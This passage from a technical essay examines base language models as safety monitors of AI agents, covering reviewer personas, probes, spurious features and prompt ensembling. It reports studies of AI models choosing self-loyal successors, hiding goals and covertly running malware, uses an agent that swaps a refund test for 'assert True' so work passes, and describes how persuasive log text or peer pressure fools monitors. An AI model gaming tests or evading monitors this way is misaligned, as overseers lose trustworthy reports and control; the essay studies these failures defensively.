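The professor's prompt described a character, but a prompt can also give examples of what the character says. Choi and Li (2024), in *Beyond Helpfulness and Harmlessness*, compared the two approaches. They showed models a series of statements and asked whether the model would say each one. Half the statements fitted a given persona, such as "agreeableness", so guessing would score 50%. Vicuna, a chat model made from the Llama 2 base model without preference training, scored 50.0% when the prompt named the persona and 50.4% when it described the persona in a sentence. With three well-chosen example statements, it scored 78.6%.

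The best examples were ones that the persona would be likely to write and other people wouldn't. To find them, Choi and Li trained a copy of the model on the persona's statements and picked those with the highest

log p(statement | persona's copy) − log p(statement | original model).

"Please add a comment here" would score low as a sign of a strict reviewer because anyone might write it. "Put the assertion back. A test that can't fail isn't a test" would score higher, and including a few remarks like that earlier in the document would probably convey strictness better than the word "strict".

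Even so, the one base model in the study, GPT-J, was weak at taking on personas. It scored between 51% and 67% with three examples, depending on how Choi and Li chose them, while Llama 2's chat version reached 88%. GPT-J is small and old, and the prompts were phrased as requests, which suits a chat model better. The test also measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether any persona judges well.

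A document's source is another clue about its author. Hubinger and colleagues suggested training models on text labelled with its web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 8 billion parameters in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They then invented a fitting address for each of ten benchmarks, such as factquizmaster.com for a science quiz. With five exemplars in the prompt, adding the address raised the average score by 0.1 points, to 55.8, for an ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter base model and by 0.5 points for a model trained with addresses.

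The address may have added little because the prompt already contained exemplars. Without exemplars, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7 on a test of common sense when given no address, 60.9 with the address of a real trivia site, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Style was easier to change than accuracy, and a Wikipedia address made even the ordinary model's text less toxic. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also finds that training with such labels makes models easier to steer, and warns that people could use this to get untruthful text. A header from a respected company's review system is therefore easy to add, but in most existing base models it may improve the tone of the notes more than the verdict.

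### Expert labels in chat models

Expert labels add little to chat models' accuracy and can reduce it. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six chat models. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. The coding score was also 0.65 points out of ten lower with the coding expert persona. The paper cites an earlier study of 162 roles that found no reliable benefit, although other studies have reported gains on some tasks.

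One of the 12, a "Safety Monitor", raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. But refusing a request is different from judging someone else's work. The gain could also come entirely from the model refusing more requests of every kind, and checking this would require testing it on harmless requests as well.

Personas had little effect on how accurately strong judges checked solutions. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested strict, lenient, safety-minded and other personas on the best of its small chat-model judges, and accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. The prompt included the reference answer, so a persona could add little knowledge. An expert identity had a similarly small effect in Zhang's test on harmful responses.

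These results may not carry over to base models, where a persona could have a smaller or larger effect. Hu and colleagues argue that models learn to follow persona prompts during instruction tuning. On their account, a persona strengthens behaviour learned at that stage, such as refusing or keeping to a format, and interferes with recalling facts from pre-training. A base model never had that training, so it might avoid the interference but also respond less to the persona. But a chat model already answers as a careful assistant, so telling it to be careful changes little. A base model may write like a bored forum user by default, which leaves more room for improvement.

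The results for GPT-3 and GPT-J suggest that a reviewer persona will help only modestly. It makes sense to include ordinary professional details to rule out jokers and careless posters, but not to expect extra credentials to help.

### A human reviewer or an AI monitor

The heading of a review could name a person, such as Osei, or an "Automated safety monitor". The web contains many real reviews by people but less text about AI systems that watch other AI systems, and much of what people have written about AI is fiction. Marks and colleagues show that such fiction can surface even in a chat model's output. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover.

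In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how such text affects a base model placed in an AI's role. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For one version, the researchers removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the web text. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, amounting to about 1% of the training data. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

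Each model then answered 4,174 questions, all of which opened with a statement that the model was an AI assistant. Every question offered a good action and a tempting bad one, such as building a successor loyal to the model's developers or one loyal to the model itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

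| Text about AI in the training data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples made far more difference than removing bad ones, and the effect persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The questions were simple two-way choices and pre-training was too expensive to repeat, so small differences, such as 45% against 51%, deserve less weight than large ones.

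Tice and colleagues tested what a simulated AI would do and never asked it to judge another system, so applying their results to monitors is an inference. If the same expectations affect verdicts, a base model trained on ordinary web text might predict that an AI monitor will cover for the agent more often than a human would. But the agent in the refund case is also an AI, so a model that predicts misbehaviour from AI systems might be more likely to treat the edit as suspicious, whoever reviews it. The first effect would lower scores and the second would raise them, and neither would necessarily help the model tell a bad edit from a good one.

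The label "monitor" can also suggest rule-based software or a modern chat model, which reach verdicts in different ways. Until someone tests the alternatives, a human reviewer with an ordinary job is the safer default.

### The reviewer's faults

Simulating a human reviewer also reproduces human faults, and a better simulation can reproduce more of them. Lin and colleagues found that the larger models in a family were generally less truthful. When the prompt asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's output was that you smash a mirror, while the largest's was that you get seven years of bad luck. Some later models improved again at the largest sizes. A fault does more harm when it varies from item to item, because a constant fault doesn't change how the items rank.

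The tendency to approve is mostly harmless in this sense because lowering the threshold compensates for it, as it would for the audit log's many "none" entries.

Politeness is a worse problem, because a reviewer may write "Could we maybe keep the old assertion?" and then approve the edit, so the verdict token doesn't reflect the objection. People are probably also gentler with senior colleagues, which would make the score depend on who wrote the code. Leaving out the author's name avoids this. To keep politeness from hiding objections, the form can ask a factual question, such as "Does the test still check the refund?", which a polite reviewer can answer without seeming to reject anyone's work.

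Professional caution leads reviewers to object to whatever looks unusual. This would raise the score of the refund edit, but also the score of a genuine repair to a faulty test. Fashion also matters. Reviewers complain about long functions one year and missing type annotations another, so a date in the heading may change which complaints the model predicts. A clumsy but honest edit could then score higher than a tidy one that removes a check.

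### An experiment on safety items

No published study appears to have varied the reviewer's identity for a base model judging agents' actions. A clean experiment would keep the item, the document format and the verdict words fixed, and change only the lines about the reviewer. Those lines could describe:

- nobody in particular, or a person with irrelevant details of the same length
- an engineer, or an expert in the relevant kind of code
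- a strict reviewer or a lenient one
- a member of the agent's own team, or an outside auditor
- an AI monitor

The two alternatives in each of the first four lines bring the total to nine reviewers. Five wordings of each and 500 records would take 22,500 predictions per model. A second version of the experiment should replace the descriptions with a few of the reviewer's earlier comments, since Choi and Li's results suggest these have more effect. Each base model should run alongside its chat version.

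The labels need care because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can both be right by their own standards. *FlexGuard* (2026) makes the correct label in content moderation depend on a strictness setting, so the same item can be acceptable under one policy and not under another. Human annotators could likewise label each agent record under both a strict policy and a lenient one. The strict persona's verdicts should then match the strict labels better than the default reviewer's verdicts do, even after the default reviewer's threshold is adjusted.

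The main measures would be the flag rate at a fixed threshold, the AUROC, and the share of unsafe items caught when false alarms are limited to 1% of safe ones. The total probability of the two verdict tokens would reveal changes in vocabulary. To isolate strictness, researchers could compare each item's log-odds under a persona with its log-odds under the default reviewer and fit a line:

persona's score = a × default score + c.

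If every item falls on the line and *a* is positive, the persona hasn't changed the ranking, and changing the threshold would have the same effect. Items far from the line are more informative. Added knowledge should move unsafe items above the line and safe items below it. Loyalty should be detectable when researchers change only whose agent made the edit.

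## Does the model judge what the prompt asks about?

A monitor's verdicts can be confident and consistent and still depend on the wrong property of the item. Suppose a test set contains 50 unsafe edits, 45 of which touch a test file, and 50 safe edits, five of which do. A model that flagged every edit touching a test file and passed the rest would get 90% of them right, and rewording the prompt might not change any verdicts. But it would flag a genuine repair of a faulty test as well as the refund edit, and it would pass an edit that removed a refund limit from the payment code.

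A salient feature is a property of the item that the model picks up readily, whether or not the prompt asks about it. Training text can lead models to confuse such features with the truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that truth in natural text is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears. A method that seems to detect truth may therefore be detecting one of these other features.

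### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied methods that search a model's internal activations for what it knows, without using labels. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS). For a film review, CCS makes two versions of the text, one ending in the claim that the review is positive and the other in the claim that it is negative. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the activations, gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the sum over all reviews of

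loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite claims. The second term penalises a probe that gives both claims a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the reviews. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every review that mentions a dog, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for all the others. Its loss would be zero even though it ignores whether the reviewer liked the film. The property a trained probe picks up therefore depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

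Their experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5. With ordinary prompts to Chinchilla, CCS and two other label-free methods separated positive reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the methods often sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

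In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. An instruction-tuned T5 showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

In another test, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer for companies, out of dislike for capitalism. The prompt explained this habit and left Alice's answer on the final text blank. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answer Alice would have given. The other methods mostly gave the true topic.

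These results come from probes, so they don't show that a prompted verdict would also follow Alice's opinion. A prompt states the question, whereas CCS has to find a pattern on its own. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text, rather than tracking her beliefs. The model still contained the information about the reviews, since a probe trained with labels worked well in all their experiments.

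They expect better methods to have a similar problem. Representing the beliefs of many people and groups helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. A document frame is meant to elicit one such set of beliefs, the simulated reviewer's. If the item contains another person's opinion, the verdict may reflect that opinion instead.

### Poems about the sun

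Wen and colleagues argue that internal coherence maximization, their method for finding labels that fit together, handles this problem better than CCS because each label must also be predictable from the others. It scored 91% on their truthfulness task, compared with 63% for CCS, but they also designed a test to make it fail.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the word "sun" and defined that poem as the better one. They asked the base model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because this preference is unrelated to what the model has learned about good poetry.

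Nobody could have passed this test, so failing it is little evidence against the model. The result does show that labels can be consistent with each other and still not reflect what the user wanted. It would be more worrying if the prompt stated the criterion clearly and the verdicts still depended on something else.

### When the prompt names the right property

Canavan and colleagues tested for this with Llama 3.1 base models. Their prompting methods were a zero-shot prompt, exemplars with random labels, and bootstrapped exemplars, whose labels came from the model's own earlier verdicts. Each method scored an item by its log-odds, without having the model reason first. They also tested several kinds of probe, including CCS and an "easy-to-hard" probe. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder task.

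The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter model for the tests of salient features. The maths items each contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and the model judged the claim "Response 1 more correct than Response 2". The researchers made one randomly chosen solution stand out. In one version, they added the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer. In the others, they changed the solution's punctuation or tense. The political statements came from a fact-checking website, and the comments came from news sites. All these prompts ended with "I think this claim is".

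| Items | What the prompt asked about | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | Which is more correct | A professor's answer | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| Maths solutions | Which is more correct | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Maths solutions | Which is more correct | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political statements | Whether the statement is factually correct | Left-wing or right-wing | Verdicts mostly matched political leaning better |
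| News comments | Whether the comment is sexually explicit | Toxicity | Verdicts mostly matched toxicity as well or better |

The professor's answer was right only half the time, so it was useless as evidence, but the model had no information showing this. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a maths problem is usually some evidence of the correct answer. The result agrees with Yao and colleagues' findings on claims attributed to a professor.

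The political test is more troubling because the competing feature was already in the data. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods' predictions matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions still matched political leaning better for every method except one kind of probe ensemble (discussed in the next section). Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more salient to the model than truth.

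Another possible reason is that a model of this size lacks the knowledge to check a claim about, for example, a state's budget, and so judges the statement's politics instead, which are usually clear from its wording. A larger model could do better in that case, but would not necessarily help if the cause were salience alone. Either way, anyone who read the verdicts as fact-checks would be misled.

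On the news comments, only bootstrapped prompts produced verdicts that matched sexual explicitness better than toxicity when the prompt asked about explicitness. Bootstrapping had no similar success with the political statements, so it isn't a reliable fix.

### Harmless and malicious shell commands

Canavan and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of base models on an AI agent's actions. Each item was a ten-step sequence of shell commands. GPT-4o mini had written most of the commands, either while doing a system administrator's task honestly or while secretly trying to download and run dummy malware. The data contained 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, with about two safe sequences for every malicious one. No task appeared in both the training and test sets.

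The researchers set the share of safe sequences in the training set to 50%, 99% or 100%. The prompts drew their exemplars from this set, and most of the probes were trained on it. The 99% and 100% settings are closer to real monitoring. In those settings, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe doesn't use the training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. The zero-shot prompt doesn't use the training set either, but it didn't exceed 0.75.

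The probe's result suggests that the larger model's activations contained more information about malicious commands than the prompts brought out. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in the blog post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorted them by length would have learned almost nothing about malice.

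Imbalance should harm CCS in particular. Before training the probe, CCS subtracts the average activation of the texts ending in "Yes" from each of those texts, and does the same for the texts ending in "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the final word. But if every item in the training set is safe, "No" is always the right answer to whether it is suspicious, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between right and wrong answers. A companion test on maths only partly supported this. CCS did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong.

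The prompt for the shell commands was also odd for a base model. It used Llama's chat format, which puts special markers around a system message and a user's turn, and a base model may never have learned what those markers mean. The system message addressed the model as a security expert and told it to answer only Yes or No. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how a base model would do with a review transcript or an incident report.

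The question also doesn't match the labels. The prompt asked whether the sequence was *suspicious*, and said that any command that didn't directly help with the task was suspicious, while the labels recorded whether the agent was trying to run malware. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. If its commands were clumsy or irrelevant, a monitor that followed the instructions would have flagged many safe sequences. A method that picked up on the weaker model's style could also have scored higher. So AUROC on this dataset partly measures things other than how well a method detects malice.

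### Confident answers to questions without one

A good monitor should score correct answers very high, incorrect ones very low, and opinions on questions with no factual answer somewhere in between. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty, and asked the 70-billion-parameter model to judge both in the same format.

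Their measure of this gives the two kinds of item equal weight:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores.

Relative confidence would be 1 if every opinion got the same score, in the middle of the maths scores, and 0.5 if the opinions' scores were spread out exactly like the maths scores. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. When opinions and maths items have the same average score, a value of 0.6 means the opinions' scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores.

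The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to tell maths from politics, which also lowers the measure by pushing the two averages apart. Bootstrapped prompts ranked the maths solutions well but ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct, as one would expect if each round of exemplars reinforced a leaning in the first verdicts. The mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues admit, and few monitors will read algebra and political opinions together.

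But safety reviews do contain questions of this kind, such as whether an agent may repair a faulty test without asking. A base model may still give the repair a score of 0.95 or 0.05, and a reader couldn't tell from the score that it was a guess about policy. For comparison, the researchers also tried prompts whose exemplars labelled opinions "indeterminate". A safety form could include "depends on policy" as a verdict. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, so a developer would need to check that the model uses the option.

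### Asking about something else

A developer can easily check for these problems by keeping the item and the frame the same and changing only the question. If the original question is "Does this change remove a check?", the developer can run the same records with "Does this change touch a test file?" and "Is the report confident in tone?" The scores should change with the question. If the same records score as most suspicious under all three, the model is probably responding to something other than the question.

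Replacing "acceptable" with "unacceptable", as an earlier section suggested, catches a model that agrees with any claim, but it doesn't show what the model is judging. A model that responds only to whether an edit changes a test file would pass this check perfectly, calling every such edit unacceptable under one wording and not acceptable under the other. Farquhar and colleagues found this weakness in CCS.

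Edits that remove checks often touch test files, so the two scores should rise and fall together to some extent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows how to separate this real overlap from a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression affects every specific rating. In it, 12 language models marked essays on several traits. The raw correlations between traits averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, mostly because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical adjustment for differences in overall essay quality, the correlation averaged 0.26. Trained human markers had correlations of 0 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, so the models' average was no higher than the human figure on the second set.

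To limit such effects, each question should have its own run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the judge one criterion at a time in its main experiments.

Consistency across repeated runs can't replace these checks. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that answering any question about the judge itself requires either reference labels or varied phrasings, and that standard reliability statistics also depend on the samples being scored. A monitor could have excellent reliability on the 100 edits at the start of this section and still detect only test files.

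### Changing one property at a time

Swapping the question shows that something is wrong, and pairs of items can show what. The developer writes two versions of a record that differ in a single property and compares their log-odds scores. Crossing two properties gives four versions. In this invented example, the question is whether the change removes a check:

| | Touches a test file | Leaves test files alone |
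|---|---|---|
| Removes a check | `assert True` replaces the refund test: 1.8 | Deletes the upper limit on refunds: −0.9 |
| Removes no check | Corrects a faulty expected value: 1.6 | Renames a variable: −1.2 |

Removing a check raises the score by 0.2 in one column and 0.3 in the other, an average of 0.25. Touching a test file raises it by 2.7 in one row and 2.8 in the other, an average of 2.75. The monitor therefore responds eleven times as strongly to touching a test file, which the prompt didn't ask about. It catches the refund edit at a threshold of 0, but the other three cells show that its score doesn't depend mainly on whether a check was removed.

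A developer can test the influence of opinions in the same way, by adding "A senior engineer has approved this change" to a random half of the records. This adapts Alice's test by replacing the film expert with an engineer. If the added sentence lowers the score more than restoring the deleted assertion does, the approval affects the monitor's score more than the code does.

Developers of trained safety classifiers already use such pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training a classifier on pairs of requests that share a topic and surface wording but differ in intent, so that it doesn't treat every mention of "malware" or "chlorine gas" as harmful. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses over 1,500 pairs of images that differ only in what makes one of them unsafe, and reports that models that read both images and text struggle to tell them apart. Neither paper tests base models, but the pairs work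 the same way with any judge.

The opposite kind of pair changes the surface and keeps the right answer. *UNMASK* (2026) gives an example that starts from two contradictory sentences about Nepal, one stating that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take a certain form and the other that neither may. A classifier could label them a contradiction just from the contrast between extreme words such as "both" and "neither", which is a strong sign of contradiction in that dataset. The rewritten version removes those words and keeps the contradiction. In the refund case, the developer could replace `assert True` with a less conspicuous line that also always passes, such as one that compares the refund with itself, and the score should stay high.

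Exemplars need the same care, because they can fit two rules at once. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives models exemplars that are obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. These fit both the rule of judging whether a claim is true and the rule of judging whether it sounds true. The test items are common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, so a model that goes by what sounds true will do badly. Models moved back and forth between the two rules during pre-training, so more training didn't steadily improve them. A safety prompt has the same ambiguity if its unsafe exemplars all look suspicious. Its test set should include sabotage that looks tidy and honest work that looks careless.

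The simplest way to summarise such a test is to report the share of pairs in which the unsafe version scores higher. Guessing gives 50%, with a standard error of five percentage points for 100 pairs. The developer should report the share separately for each property, because a monitor that gets 90 easy pairs right and fails all ten that involve a confident report would still score 90% overall.

Pairs only cover properties that someone has thought to vary. Canavan and colleagues worry most about features that people can't detect, and about uses such as catching AI systems that break the law in ways no human would notice. Such cases have no reference labels, so a monitor that tracks the wrong property could keep producing plausible scores until something goes badly wrong.

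## What is gained by combining several prompts?

Two wordings of the same question can give the refund edit scores of 0.30 and 0.70, and the scores don't show which wording to trust. A monitor can run both and average the results. Averaging usually gives better probabilities, but it improves the ranking of items much less. It also can't correct a mistake that every prompt produces, such as treating every edit to a test file as suspicious.

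### What to vary

Prompts can differ in their format, reviewer, wording, exemplars, verdict words and order of options. Some of these changes work best in matched pairs. Suppose the log-odds of "unsafe" are 1.2 when the letter A stands for unsafe and −0.4 when B does. Averaging the two gives 0.4 and cancels the model's bias toward A, which added 0.8 to the first score and subtracted 0.8 from the second. Swapping "acceptable" and "unacceptable" cancels a tendency to agree with claims in the same way, but random rewording may not cancel either bias.

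A developer can also split the exemplars among several prompts. *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023) illustrates this with six exemplars divided into three prompts of two. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) puts one exemplar in each prompt and multiplies the probabilities, so the order of the exemplars can't affect the result. But multiplying treats each prompt as independent evidence. Four prompts that each give 0.8 would produce a combined score of 0.996, even though all four scores come from the same model reading the same item.

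### Ways of merging the scores

In this invented example, five prompts score three changes. The first two changes are unsafe and the third is safe.

| Change | Five scores | Mean probability | Mean log-odds, as a probability | Votes above 0.5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assert True` replaces the refund test | 0.70, 0.60, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Deletes the upper limit on refunds | 0.02, 0.02, 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 1 of 5 | 0.95 |
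| Corrects a faulty expected value | 0.20, 0.30, 0.10, 0.85, 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1 of 5 | 0.85 |

Only one prompt, perhaps the one with a payments specialist, leads the model to flag the deleted limit. Taking the highest score keeps that objection, while a majority vote discards it and both averages reduce its weight. But taking the highest score also keeps the one mistaken objection to the genuine repair, and ranks the repair above the refund edit.

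The mean probability and the mean log-odds differ most when one prompt is extremely confident, because a single overconfident prompt can almost override the others when log-odds are averaged. If four prompts give 0.8 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the mean probability is 0.64, but the mean log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.32.

The choice of rule greatly affects the number of false alarms. Suppose each of five prompts flags 1% of safe actions and catches 40% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. In the log of 10,000 actions with ten unsafe ones, a single prompt would raise about 100 false alarms and catch four unsafe actions. Flagging every action that at least one prompt flags, which is the highest-score rule with a fixed threshold, would raise about 490 false alarms and catch nine unsafe actions. A majority vote would raise fewer than one false alarm and catch three. Real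 prompts share many of their errors, so the results of both rules would differ less from those of a single prompt.

A fair comparison of ways to combine monitors sets each one's threshold so that all have the same false positive rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this for pairs of different monitors. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 108 of 344 requests when each kept its own threshold for a 1% false positive rate and either could raise an alarm, but the pair's false positive rate was 1.8%. When that rate was held to 1%, the pair missed 163. Averaging the two monitors' ranks instead of their scores reduced the misses to 133, but it helped no other pair and hurt every pair that included the weaker Llama Guard 3.

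For rare cases, the mean probability is a reasonable default if all the prompts contain the same question. The highest score makes more sense if each prompt targets a different violation, such as a removed check or a leaked password, because the other prompts aren't designed to detect it. Using the highest score requires a much stricter threshold, so with five independent prompts, each could flag only about 0.2% of safe actions if the total is to stay at 1%. The scores also need a common scale, or the prompt that tends to score highest will cause most of the alarms. A majority vote suits rare cases worst, because it overrides a flag from a single prompt and ignores how high each score is.

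Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* combined prompts differently, drawing one of 16 principles about harm at random for each training label. The preference model trained on these labels was notably more robust than one trained with a single principle. The averaging happens during training, as the preference model learns from labels made under all 16 principles. A monitor that drew one prompt per item would not average over prompts, so each score would keep the noise of its own prompt.

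### The errors that averaging leaves behind

Call the difference between an item's score and the score it ought to have the error. Suppose the errors of n prompts all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the average error contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If r, the correlation between the prompts' errors, is 0.6, averaging eight prompts leaves 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65, or 65% of the variance of a single prompt's error. The typical size of an error falls by only about 19%, because it depends on the square root of the variance. A hundred prompts would leave 60.4% of the variance, and no number of prompts would leave less than 60%, because averaging removes only the error that comes from each prompt's wording, not the error that all the prompts share.

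In this formula, r is the correlation between the prompts' errors. Two perfect prompts would have closely correlated scores but no errors, so a high correlation between raw scores isn't a bad sign in itself. A developer with labelled items can estimate r by correlating the prompts' scores among the safe items and, separately, among the unsafe ones.

The reciprocal of the formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives the number of independent prompts that would do as well as the n correlated ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine chat models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.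 Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and having the models reason first raised it to 0.46.

Evidence is mixed on whether different models share fewer errors than different prompts for one model. Zhang found that the average agreement between safety prompts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the prompts were divided among three judge models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, even if different companies made them.

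A majority vote can make a shared error worse. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six model reviewers judged whether items were harmful. Showing them a message in which their peers gave the wrong verdict raised the average reviewer's false positive rate from 56.5% to 87.5%, and the majority then flagged every harmless item. Similarly, if an agent's log contains a persuasive claim that `assert True` is the correct repair, every prompt includes that claim, and voting could turn a moderate shift towards "safe" into near-unanimous approval.

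Combining more varied signals sometimes helps. Only an ensemble of probes that read different directions in the model's activations passed the political test by Canavan and colleagues, but such ensembles didn't reliably help on the other tests.

### Early work on base models

*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) tested prompt combinations mostly on base models. The first test used GPT-J on two tasks that involve judging whether a statement follows from a text. A majority vote over five standard prompts with different exemplars was 2.2 points more accurate than the average prompt on one task and 2 points less accurate on the other.

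The prompts' errors overlapped heavily. Among the items that at least one of two prompts got wrong, both were wrong on about 42% when only the exemplars differed, and on about 40% when the templates differed. Changing the template made the errors only slightly more independent than changing the exemplars did. Two independent prompts with 60% accuracy would both be wrong on 25% of such items. If the real prompts had that accuracy, the overlaps would imply an error correlation of about 0.3.

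Their method has the model turn each statement into a question and then answer it, using three to six versions of these two steps. To combine the answers, it estimates how accurate each version is without any labels, a technique called weak supervision. The simplest form of the idea needs three prompts with independent errors. Suppose prompts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Prompt 1's accuracy, rescaled in the same way, is then

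√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

which means it is right 90% of the time. Arora and colleagues also estimated which prompts depend on each other, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

Weak supervision beat majority voting by up to 8.7 points and was at most 1 point worse on any of the 20 tasks. The paper's headline gain of 10.2 points over ordinary few-shot prompts is the average for the individual question-and-answer prompts before any merging, so it comes from a better format rather than from combining prompts. None of the tasks concerned safety. On an agent's log, nearly all agreement between prompts would be about safe actions, so it would show little about how well each prompt catches unsafe ones.

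### Fifteen prompts on safety labels

The most thorough test on safety labels uses chat models that read images as well as text. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave seven such models 15 wordings of the same safety question on two benchmarks. For a single item, the probability of "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings.

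The scores were compared by their average log loss on the correct label. If two prompts give an unsafe item probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being unsafe, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while the loss of their mean probability, 0.5, is 0.69. The mean of all 15 prompts had a lower loss than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations. Averaging three prompts typically achieved 60% of the improvement that all 15 gave over a single prompt, and averaging seven achieved 83%. Among 13 merging rules that need no labels, the mean probability had the lowest loss in 12 combinations. The mean log-odds ranked about tenth on average, as one would expect if some prompts are badly overconfident.

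The ranking improved much less. The mean had a higher AUROC than the median prompt in only nine of the 14 combinations. On the second benchmark, the mean's probabilities were worse than giving every item 50%, with an average loss of 0.74 compared with 0.69.

With labelled items, the developer has the alternative of choosing one good prompt. The researchers set each threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items in the first benchmark's training data, then kept it fixed. These are the averages over the seven models:

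| Score | First benchmark: caught | False positive rate | Second benchmark: caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 prompts | 29.7% | 6.0% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| Prompt with the lowest loss | 17.2% | 5.4% | 28.9% | 17.4% |
| Prompt that caught most at the 5% limit | 30.7% | 5.9% | 35.6% | 16.2% |

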